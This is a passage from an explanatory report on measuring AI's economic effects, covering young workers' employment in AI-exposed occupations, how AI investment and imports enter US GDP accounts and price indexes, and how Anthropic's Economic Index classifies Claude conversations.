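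This explains why a freeze would appear first among the young, but not why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where more people start before age 22. They also find that the rate at which workers age out of the youngest band has not changed meaningfully.

Unemployment-insurance claims also suggest an early start. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* estimates the risk of being on unemployment benefit by dividing the number of claimants in each broad occupation by the number of workers. This risk is usually much lower in exposed occupations, but the difference narrowed sharply from early 2022 and did not narrow further after ChatGPT's release. Many new graduates cannot claim benefits, so these data leave out much of the group the "Canaries" study is about.

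### Interest rates, overhiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as the advertisements peaked. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that exposed jobs are concentrated in industries sensitive to borrowing costs, such as information and finance. The study of unemployment claims supports their argument. In its statistical model, exposure appears to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappears once the model lets exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates.

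Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same idea by adjusting for estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, and it made almost no difference. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed group without the adjustment and by 17.8 points with it. They acknowledge that the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and then fell.

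Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but this does not fully explain the gap. In the version of the sample used to test this, excluding those companies shrinks the gap only from 19.3 to 16.6 points, and excluding computer occupations barely changes it. Exposed occupations in general did have a pandemic boom. Their employment of young workers, relative to the least exposed occupations, rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, leaving it about 17 points below where it started.

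Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 18 to 9 points, and in another version of the sample it falls to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. If something else has harmed the market for graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But AI may be replacing the knowledge people learn at university, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The data can't show which is right, so the range is more useful than any single figure.

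A general lack of hiring may also be part of the explanation. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which new entrants suffer first because they depend most on vacancies.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. Junior staff need supervision and learn from people around them, so remote work makes them more costly to employ and slower to train. It also affects largely the same occupations as AI. Rankings of 683 occupations by remote work and by AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

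The researchers used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They compared occupations one standard deviation above and below the average for AI exposure, and did the same for remote-work exposure. Taken separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in one model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

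One objection to Lambert and Schindler's result is that they measured remote work more accurately than AI. Their remote-work measure comes from what employers offered in job advertisements in 2021 and 2022, while their AI measure comes from a language model's estimate of what AI could do. When two causes overlap, a statistical analysis tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured with less error. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They had no equally broad measure of which firms had adopted AI.

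Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same model on ADP's records and got the opposite result. The effect of AI exposure grew when they added remote work, and the effect of remote work shrank. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler identified junior staff mainly from job titles and work history, while the ADP version used age. However, the ADP version also finds a significant difference between 2018 and 2019, before either remote work or generative AI had spread, which casts doubt on its results. Neither analysis is strong enough to refute the other.

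The two causes may also have worked together. The economist David Deming suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work separated routine office tasks from the rest of the job and made them machine-readable.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations imply different things about what should happen next.

| Main cause | What should happen to young workers in exposed jobs |
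|---|---|
| AI | The gap widens as AI improves, whatever interest rates do, and most where people use AI to automate tasks |
| Interest rates or weak hiring | The gap closes as borrowing costs fall and hiring recovers |
| Technology overhiring | The gap stops growing once the excess has gone, and stays mainly in technology |
| Remote work | Junior hiring stays low in remote jobs, even those with little AI exposure, and holds up in exposed jobs that people do on site |

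So far, the evidence suggests that neither interest rates nor overhiring is the only cause, since the gap has widened for more than three years and appears outside the technology sector. Remote work alone also doesn't seem to explain it, because in the ADP data young workers did worse in exposed jobs even when those jobs can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Family therapists would be a useful comparison, since they can work remotely but have relatively little exposure to AI.

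Iscenko and Curto Millet would also track pay, because they would expect AI to affect wages as well as the number of jobs. The lack of a clear change in base pay supports their view, although employers are often slow to adjust wages. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they don't know whether the gap will grow, stabilise or reverse.

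### Job advertisements

Lightcast collects job advertisements from more than 220,000 online sources every day and sells data on them. Its software removes duplicates, assigns each advertisement an occupation and an industry, and extracts details such as the skills and experience required. The large job-search site Indeed publishes an index of the advertisements posted there, measured against their level in February 2020.

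Job postings can show a change in employers' plans before it appears in payroll data. If a firm stops advertising jobs in March, its headcount may fall only gradually as people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' headline comparison starts in November 2022, so by itself it could not show that employers had begun to cut back on hiring in spring 2022.

Most findings from job postings give little support to the idea that AI hit junior jobs first. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) used Lightcast data to test whether postings for exposed occupations had fallen disproportionately since ChatGPT's release. According to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, the New York Fed's researchers found that the relative decline began before the release, and that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations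 fell at similar rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that junior and senior postings fell at similar rates in these occupations.

However, the number of job postings can differ from the number of hires. A firm may hire ten people from one posting, hire without posting, or post a job it never fills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI itself leads employers to post jobs they are less serious about filling. If writing a posting takes a minute instead of an hour, postings could rise while hiring falls.

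Many job postings also don't state how much experience the employer wants, and the omission doesn't always mean that beginners can apply. Lambert and Schindler correct for the missing information by giving more weight to some of the postings that do state it. If only half the postings of a certain type give a figure, each of those counts twice. This works only if the postings that omit the figure resemble those that include it.

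### Career profiles

Revelio Labs builds employment histories from online profiles, mostly on LinkedIn. A typical record contains a person's employer, job title, location and start date. Revelio estimates the seniority of each job from its title and the person's earlier jobs, and estimates salaries with a model. It also supplies weights to correct for office workers being more likely to have a profile.

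The economists Hosseini and Lichtinger combined such profiles with job advertisements to study 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment then fell at these firms relative to others, while senior employment changed little. Lambert and Schindler note that the cause was slower hiring, not more departures. Unlike exposure scores, this design compares firms by something they did about AI. But firms that advertise such jobs may differ from other firms in many ways. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* points out that in the study's overall figures, junior employment had already begun to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022.

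People may leave a lost job on their profiles for months or delay adding a new one, so data for the most recent months are the least reliable. Changes in job titles could also distort the junior share. If companies stopped using the word "junior", Revelio's software might classify the same new graduates as more senior, and the share would fall even though employers were hiring the same people.

The date when a data set ends can also create a false trend. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* uses about 10.6 million profiles to measure how long graduates took to find their first job. Before 2023, graduates who went into exposed jobs found work faster than their classmates. In the full data, this advantage became a disadvantage for the classes of 2023 and 2024. But the data ended in December 2024, so the researchers had followed these classes for less time than earlier ones. When they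 counted only jobs that began within 12 months of May of the graduation year, the class of 2023 still had its advantage, which showed that the apparent reversal came from the cut-off date.

### Reliance on private suppliers

The companies that hold these records decide who can use them. ADP's contract bars the Stanford researchers from publishing the payroll data, so other economists can examine the code and download summary results but cannot rerun the analysis on the original records to check the 19 percent figure. ADP also funds the Stanford lab and has the right to review the "Canaries" paper to prevent the disclosure of confidential information. There is no evidence that this influenced the findings, and "Canaries" includes results that weaken its main finding.

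A supplier can also change its data without meaning to affect research. In September and October 2025, the share of workers in the ADP sample with no occupation code jumped. The researchers could fill many of the gaps because they had each worker's history, but someone with only one month's records could have mistaken the missing codes for job losses. A company that sells its data can also raise the price, which could end a series if its researchers can't pay.

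Suppliers can also withdraw their data. For years ADP gave the Federal Reserve anonymised payroll records, which the Fed's economists used to build their own measures of employment. ADP stopped supplying the records in 2025, shortly before that October's government shutdown interrupted the official surveys and increased the Fed's need for an independent source.

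## How AI enters gross domestic product

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period, is the broadest official measure of production. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates it every quarter. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that BEA's accounts have no line for AI. Economists have to infer its contribution from broader categories such as computers, software and research.

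BEA's main method adds up spending on final products:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. Investment means spending on things that last, such as buildings, machines, software and research, plus any change in stocks of unsold goods. Imports have a minus sign because C, I and G already include purchases of foreign products.

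The formula leaves out intermediate inputs, which are goods and services that a business uses up in making something else, such as the flour in bread. The price of a loaf already covers the cost of the flour, so adding the baker's flour purchases would count them twice.

### Where each kind of AI spending goes

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by economists at the Bank of Italy, sorts AI spending into these categories. The table adds a few cases.

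| Spending | Where it enters the accounts | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company buys servers made abroad | Investment and imports | None |
| It puts up a data-centre building | Investment in structures | Rises, except for imported materials |
| A firm buys a long-term licence for American software | Investment in software | Rises |
| A firm's own programmers write software for it | Investment in software | Rises by the estimated cost |
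| A developer trains a new model | Investment in research and development | Rises |
| A business subscribes to a chatbot | Intermediate input | None |
| A household subscribes to a chatbot | Consumption | Rises |
| A government department runs models on an American cloud | Government spending | Rises |
| A foreign firm rents computers in an American data centre | Exports | Rises |

A business subscription can still raise GDP indirectly. Suppose a law firm that serves households starts paying $10,000 a year for AI. The AI company's output rises by $10,000, but the law firm's contribution to GDP falls by the same amount, because purchases from other firms are subtracted from its output. If AI then lets the law firm take on another $50,000 of work, GDP rises by $50,000, but the accounts record the gain under legal services and don't connect it to AI.

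Whether a purchase counts as investment can depend on its form as well as its purpose. A software licence bought for several years is investment, while a monthly subscription to similar software is an intermediate input. Carpinelli and colleagues also warn that statistical agencies may mistake AI servers for intermediate inputs, which would understate GDP.

Software that a firm writes for itself has no price, so BEA values it at its cost. BEA estimates that cost by scaling up programmers' pay to allow for other costs. This method could underestimate investment as AI takes over more programming. If ten programmers with AI tools write as much software as twenty did before, the firm's wage bill for programming halves. BEA's estimate of the investment would halve too, unless BEA raised its allowance for other costs.

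Training a model counts as research if the developer records it that way in its accounts. When OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model, the rent counts as part of the investment, even though Amazon's purchase of the computers was already counted as investment. Counting both is correct because GDP is a gross measure and does not deduct wear on equipment. But AI servers go out of date quickly, so part of each year's spending only replaces old ones. Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income in the long run.

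### How imports offset investment

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $60 million goes on imported servers and $40 million on American construction and installation. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. If American factories had made the servers, GDP would have risen by the full $100 million.

Importing servers does not shrink the economy, even though imports are subtracted in calculating GDP. Without the project, GDP would have been $40 million lower. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in a Russian business newspaper, wrongly concludes from the subtraction that AI investment is holding back American growth.

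Ignoring imports overstates AI's contribution to GDP growth. Carpinelli and colleagues quote the economist Jason Furman, who said that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. Foreign factories met much of that demand. In the first quarter of 2025, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104 percent, while computer imports grew at 236 percent.

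Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment, net of technology imports, added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Without subtracting imports, the first-quarter figure was above 1 point. They put the average net contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15 percent. Household consumption added far more, with 1.7 points in the second quarter and 2.4 in the third.

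In the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) extend the calculation to early 2026. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports their results in percentage points of annualised growth.

| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
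|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment before imports | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GDP growth | 0.2% | 2.1% |

AI-related investment provided about 35 percent of growth in the first quarter of 2026. In the previous quarter, it provided about 70 percent, based on BEA's current growth figure, even though its contribution in percentage points was only a fifth of the first-quarter contribution. The share was high because the rest of the economy hardly grew. Contributions in percentage points are more reliable than shares of growth, which can become very large when growth is close to zero.

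Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives different numbers from the same note, 0.63 percentage points of 1.6 percent growth. The most likely reason is that these come from an earlier estimate of the quarter's GDP.

### What the Federal Reserve calculation includes

Soto and colleagues calculate each category's contribution roughly as follows:

contribution ≈ 4 × (category's share of GDP) × (its real growth over the quarter)

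If investment in computers were 1 percent of GDP and grew by 10 percent in a quarter, it would contribute about 0.4 percentage points (4 × 1 × 0.10) to annualized GDP growth. Multiplying by four converts quarterly growth to an annual rate, and the full formula adds a small correction for compounding.

Some imported computers go to households and so were never part of business investment. The accounts do not separate the two uses, so Soto and colleagues multiply computer imports' share of GDP by the share of capital goods in total imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imported $300 billion of capital goods and $200 billion of consumer goods, they would count only 60 percent of computer imports. But data centres buy most imported servers, so the business share of computer imports is probably higher, in which case the method subtracts too little.

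The calculation also leaves out many other imports. According to Axios, the Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh found that computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports. The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Some of these go into the data centres and power facilities that the calculation counts as a gain.

The figure of 0.73 points may therefore overstate what these categories added to American output. It is also too broad a measure of AI, since it includes ordinary office computers, accounting software and power lines for factories. But it leaves out networking equipment, some of which American factories make, and any effect of AI on the firms that use it. Soto and colleagues present the figure as a rough approximation, and it is best used to compare one quarter with another.

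Some researchers try to isolate AI by extending the pre-2023 investment trend and counting any investment above it as AI. This excludes much of the ordinary spending, but the further the trend is extended, the harder it is to know what investment would have been without AI.

### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. Purchases by American households and private investors grew faster, at 5.8 percent. That measure includes what they bought from abroad, so it shows AI spending before imports are subtracted.

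Business investment grew at a 12.7 percent rate, the fastest since 2020, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Investment in computers grew at a 37.4 percent rate and investment in software at 9.6 percent. These figures come from BEA's first estimate for the quarter, which it later raised. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the increase to AI and software investment and to consumer spending.

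However, imports cancelled much of the gain. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports subtracted. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler, quoted in Kommersant, estimate that these imports subtracted about 1.5 percentage points. If both are right, AI hardware and software added almost nothing directly to growth in a quarter when headlines credited AI with the acceleration.

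Econbrowser's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers, and subtracts all imported semiconductors, including those used in American-made cars and other products. Kommersant adds that firms were hurrying to import equipment before a tariff on some chip materials took effect on 4 December. Stored imports count as additions to stocks, so they should also cancel out in GDP, but the accounts may record the shipment and the stock in different quarters.

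Some estimates still leave out imports. Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, calculates that technology investment accounted for 50.2 percent of GDP growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. In the same analysis, ING (2026) reports that technology imports tripled in two years to $60 billion a month, while exports rose from $9 billion to $17 billion.

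### Income from data centres

Building a data centre adds to GDP once, and selling its services can add more every year. BEA's production-side estimates, which add up each industry's output minus its intermediate inputs, capture some of this. Carpinelli and colleagues found that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design added 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40 percent of growth over the half-year. Their spending-based figure was lower because it covered only investment. These industries also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

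Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services to become as important to GDP as the investment needed to provide them. They estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one. At those prices, a fully used data centre earns back its cost in about a year, so annual sales would be of the same order of magnitude as the original investment.

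This forecast depends on who buys the services. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most go to final users, such as households, governments and foreign customers, or into research. They have no data on the split. Kharazian found that a small group of businesses provides most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that intermediate use may be larger than Carpinelli and colleagues assume. If so, much of the revenue would add to GDP only when those businesses produced more themselves. Rental prices could also fall as companies build more data centres.

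### BEA's attempts to measure AI production

BEA publishes GDP by industry using tables that track thousands of products from producer to buyer. Their detail varies widely. The tables distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws but have a single category for engineering services (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026, *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP*). AI chips, software, computing services and research all fall into categories that also contain other products.

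To estimate AI production, BEA would have to decide what share of each category is AI. Highfill and colleagues suggest using chip companies' financial reports, data from private research firms and the BLS count of workers by occupation. For research, they point to a 2019 government survey in which 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research, but the survey has not asked about AI consistently since. New questions on government surveys would take many years to produce usable figures.

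In June 2026, BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. They would estimate how much producing AI contributes to the economy, through activities such as data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use, but not how AI affects the firms that use it. The statistics could feed into a separate AI account.

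Highfill and Samuels approach that question by comparing industries. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, lower use of inputs and a shift towards younger and less educated workers. The shift towards younger workers is surprising, since ADP payroll records show young people faring worse in exposed jobs. Results by industry and by occupation can differ, because an industry that uses a lot of AI may hire young people for jobs with little exposure to it.

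The industry results also became less robust when Highfill and Samuels changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. The main data source for this research, BEA and BLS's *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026), still ended in 2024 after its April 2026 update, so it doesn't cover the period when business adoption sped up.

### Data as an asset

The rules for calculating GDP come from the System of National Accounts, an international standard that the United Nations and other bodies revise every decade or two. American accounts largely follow the 2008 version, which treats an organisation's spending on producing data for its own use as a running cost, like electricity. The 2025 version counts this spending as investment, so it adds to GDP.

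Arora (2026) compares data to a tractor, which a farmer uses for years to produce crops. A manufacturer can likewise use sensor readings from its machines for years to predict breakdowns. The old rules were inconsistent because they counted a database as an asset if a firm bought it but not if the firm built it for itself. BEA plans to count both as assets starting in 2028, ahead of the United Nations' target of 2029 to 2030.

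According to Santiago Calderón's BEA working paper *Toward Economics Statistics On* (2026), the new category covers only data that an organisation uses repeatedly for more than a year. By-products such as payroll records count only if the organisation deliberately keeps or organises them for another purpose. Analysing data doesn't count, and neither does gathering data for research and development, which has its own category. Data that a developer collects to train a new model would therefore probably count as research.

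The 2025 standard also classes AI systems as a type of computer software and recommends showing them as a separate item within it. To do this, BEA would face the problem that Highfill and colleagues describe, since it has no data source that separates AI from other software.

Firms do not sell the data they keep for themselves, so BEA estimates its value from the cost of producing it:

investment = workers × average pay × share of time spent producing data × allowance for other costs

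BEA uses the skills listed in a sample of Lightcast's job advertisements to estimate the share of time each occupation spends producing data. It rounds this share to the nearest 5 percent and reduces it to avoid counting research or software twice. For example, if an occupation spends 40 percent of its time producing data and 20 percent of its members mainly do research, the adjusted share is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32 percent. With 50,000 workers earning $100,000 each and an allowance that doubles labour costs, the investment would be $3.2 billion. BEA then adds up the results for all occupations.

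This method has the same weakness as the estimates of firms' own software. It starts from people's pay, so it could miss data that AI agents gather without much human work.

Counting data as an asset would raise measured past growth only slightly. Santiago Calderón finds that it would add 0.07 percentage points to annual growth from 2002 to 2024. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, use a somewhat different set of accounts and get 0.08 points. They also find that data made up about 8 percent of capital services over those years.

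Counting data as capital would have lowered measured productivity growth by 0.02 percentage points a year, even though measured output would have grown faster. Productivity growth is the part of output growth that labour, capital and other inputs do not explain. Treating data as capital adds to inputs as well as to output, so some growth that used to count as productivity becomes a return on data. Similarly, economists might attribute less of AI's effect to productivity if they measured more of the spending behind it.

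### Why the price index matters so much

All these growth figures are adjusted for price changes. To turn spending in dollars into a quantity, BEA divides it by a price index called a deflator. This works well for products that stay the same from year to year, but AI services improve so fast that the choice of deflator can matter more than the spending data.

Suppose households spend $1 billion on AI services one year and $2 billion the next, while the price of AI of a given quality falls by 90 percent. Measured output rises to 20 times its original level (2/0.1). If the deflator missed the price fall entirely, measured output would only double.

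AI can have a large effect on GDP even when it is a small part of the economy. Suppose households' AI services start at 1 percent of GDP, spending on them doubles, their price falls 90 percent, and nothing else changes. BEA measures growth once using the old year's prices and once using the new year's, then takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors. Growth is 19 percent at old prices and 1.9 percent at new prices, which gives 10.1 percent.

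| Fall in the price index | Measured output of AI services | Measured GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times as high | 1.0% |
| 50 percent | 4 times as high | 2.3% |
| 90 percent | 20 times as high | 10.1% |

The same receipts could therefore reflect ordinary or extraordinary growth in output, depending on what happened to prices. The assumptions about prices are plausible. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. These figures imply that the quality-adjusted price fell by nearly 90 percent a year. Raw computing capacity only tripled each year, so most of the estimated output growth comes from an adjustment for better algorithms.

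*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) puts the dollar value of US AI production at about $250 billion in 2025, a little under 1 percent of GDP. If BEA adopted the paper's price estimates for all of this output, measured GDP growth could rise by several percentage points. That would be a large change to base on a price index that has no agreed method of calculation yet.

Korinek and McKelvey base their price estimates partly on what developers charge for a fixed level of performance. This measures how much cheaper it has become to repeat last year's tasks. But many customers move to a newer model at a similar price, and a higher test score may be worth little to them. If a lawyer can get twenty draft contracts for the old price of one but needs only two, an index that counts this as twenty times the output overstates the gain.

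A simple price per token is also flawed because, as Soto and colleagues point out, a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens to finish a task. They also note that large customers often negotiate prices privately. Token use by Ramp's customers has recently grown much faster than their spending on tokens, but this could reflect either falling prices or a switch to cheaper models.

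#### Where errors cancel out

Errors in the deflator affect real GDP mainly when they apply to final sales of American-made goods and services, such as household subscriptions, cloud exports and software investment. If BEA overstated the rise in the price of imported servers, it would understate both real investment and real imports, and the two errors would largely cancel. If it overstated the rise in the price of AI services that businesses use as intermediate inputs, it would understate the AI industry's output and overstate its customers' contribution by about the same amount. This would distort the figures for each industry but not the total.

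Computer prices fell for decades until the AI boom, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). Real investment in computers grew at a rate of 37.4 percent, so dollar spending must have grown at about 55 percent. Some of the apparent surge in AI investment therefore comes from higher prices for scarce chips.

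#### What BEA has found about prices

BEA has no price index specifically for AI. Highfill and colleagues say BEA deflates the relevant categories with a mix of BLS price indexes, Federal Reserve data on communication equipment and its own indexes based on private data. They expect that BEA would need private data for AI prices until government agencies collect their own, and that the choice of data could substantially affect measured growth, especially for chips and servers.

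*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a separate BEA paper by Highfill and Samuels, finds that industries with heavier AI use charged lower prices, partly because they spent less on labour and materials. This would be expected if AI made production cheaper and firms passed on some of the savings. But it is only a correlation, and industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, may have had unusual price trends before they adopted it. The prices also come from the same deflators that may miss improvements in quality.

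### Free and household use

A household's AI subscription counts as consumption, but its use of a free chatbot does not, because no money changes hands. GDP also excludes most unpaid work that people do for themselves. If a woman pays an accountant $200 to prepare her tax return, GDP includes the $200. If she prepares an equally good return with a free chatbot the next year, spending on accountants falls by $200. If she spends the money on something else, GDP stays the same even though she now has both the tax return and the other purchase.

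Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the "Canaries" study, and Christos Makridis argue that omissions like this understate national income. The argument is strongest for services that people would pay a lot to keep. Even a paid subscription can understate the benefit, since someone who would pay $100 a month for a service that costs $20 adds only $20 to consumption.

One argument for treating GDP's omission of the benefits of free AI services as small is that GDP is meant to measure production at market prices, not well-being. It has always left out the difference between what people pay and what they would be willing to pay. The accounts also partly capture free services, because the servers that run a free chatbot count as investment and, if advertising funds the service, its cost is part of the price of the advertised products.

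If 100 million Americans used free AI worth $10 a month to each of them, its total value would be $12 billion a year, or about 0.04 percent of a $30 trillion economy. That is much less than the roughly 0.2 percent by which BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter output in November 2026. At $100 a month, the total would be $120 billion, or 0.4 percent. Only the increase from one year to the next would affect growth.

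The omission has therefore probably mattered little for measuring growth so far, though it could matter more if free AI replaced a large amount of paid work, such as tutoring or legal advice. BEA's *Digital Economy* research page lists work on valuing free media that dates back to 2016, but the official GDP figures still do not include that value.

### From first estimate to five-yearly overhaul

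BEA publishes each quarter's GDP several times.

| Release | Timing | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate | About 4 weeks after the quarter | First figure, with some source data missing |
| Second estimate | About 8 weeks | Fuller data, company profits and a separate measure based on income |
| Third estimate | About 12 weeks | Further data and GDP by industry |
| Annual update | Each September | Revisions to several past years |
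| Comprehensive update | About every 5 years, next in 2028 | New definitions and methods |

BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 29 October, put GDP growth at 3.4 percent. The second estimate, released on 25 November, raised it to 4.3 percent. A separate measure based on income, which in theory should equal GDP, grew by 4.4 percent, so the higher figure looks more plausible.

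Growth estimates can also change after first holding steady. BEA initially reported growth of 1.5 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) left that figure unchanged in August. By October it was 2.2 percent. For the first quarter of 2025, Carpinelli and colleagues used a figure showing the economy shrinking at a 0.6 percent rate, but the latest data Brown reports show it growing at 0.1 percent.

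These revisions are as large as most estimates of AI's net contribution to growth, so an early estimate can easily be wrong. They would also make it harder to recognise the start of a takeoff from one or two quarters of GDP. Production-side estimates take even longer, because the industry figures come only with the third estimate.

A government shutdown can delay even the first GDP estimate. After the autumn 2025 shutdown, BEA cancelled the advance and second estimates for July to September, due on 30 October and 26 November. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) replaced both on 23 December, 12 weeks after the quarter ended.

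BEA changes what counts as output in its comprehensive updates. It began counting software as investment in an earlier update and did the same for research and development in 2013. Each time, it also recalculated earlier years so that the change of definition would not look like a burst of growth. The 2028 update should likewise count data as investment and recalculate earlier years, so the growth rates BEA has published for the AI boom will change again, years after the quarters they describe.

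## Usage reports published by AI developers

AI developers' own logs record what AI does, whereas GDP shows only what people spend on it and job counts show only how many people are in work. The most detailed series based on such logs is the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025 and covers the use of Claude.

### How a conversation becomes a percentage

The index covers two kinds of traffic. Individuals mostly use the Claude.ai chat service, while businesses use an application programming interface (API) to build Claude into their own software. For its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million chat conversations and a million API records from 13 to 20 November 2025. The chat sample leaves out company accounts, and the API sample leaves out businesses that reach Claude through another firm's cloud service.

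Claude reads the conversations and answers the same questions about each one, and Anthropic's analysts see only the totals. Anthropic built this tool, originally named Clio, to protect users' privacy. It can also group similar conversations and describe each group, which can reveal uses missing from existing lists of tasks.

Suppose a woman who manages a block of flats pastes six months of rent receipts into Claude.ai. She asks which tenants are behind, requests a letter to each of them, and then asks for a firmer tone. If this conversation is in the random sample, Claude first matches it to a task in O\*NET, the catalogue of American occupations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), by Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the method. Because the catalogue has too many tasks to choose from at once, Claude picks a broad group of tasks, then narrower groups within it,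 until it reaches a single task. For these letters, that might be collecting rent, a task of property managers. The label would be the same if the user were a retired man letting out a spare flat, because Claude classifies the task and not the user's job.

Claude then assigns the conversation to one of five patterns, which Anthropic sorts into automation and augmentation.

| Pattern | What happens | Group |
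|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task with little further discussion | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user asks for corrections | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for comments on their own work | Augmentation |

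Because the manager asks for a firmer tone, the conversation is a feedback loop, which counts as automation. If she had rewritten a letter herself and worked through further drafts with Claude, the conversation would probably have counted as task iteration, which is a form of augmentation. The difference can be slight, and neither label shows whether anyone's job has changed.

Finally, Anthropic counts the labels. If 2,000 of the million conversations were about collecting rent, the published share would be 0.2 percent. With a sample this large, the standard error is only about 0.004 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

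In the API figures, each record is a single request and its reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, because nothing links an API request to earlier ones. A chat with 50 exchanges counts once, but an AI agent that sends 50 requests to finish one job has 50 chances of entering the sample, and those requests may be classified under several different tasks.

### The five measures added in January 2026

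The January report added five measures, which Anthropic calls economic primitives.

| Measure | What Claude estimates | Result on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How long the task would take with and without AI | 15 minutes with AI, 3.1 hours without |
| Skill | Years of education needed to understand the user's messages | 12.2 years |
| Purpose | Whether the task is for work, coursework or personal use | 46%, 19% and 35% |
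| Autonomy | How much the user leaves Claude to decide, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |

Autonomy differs from automation. For example, someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide.

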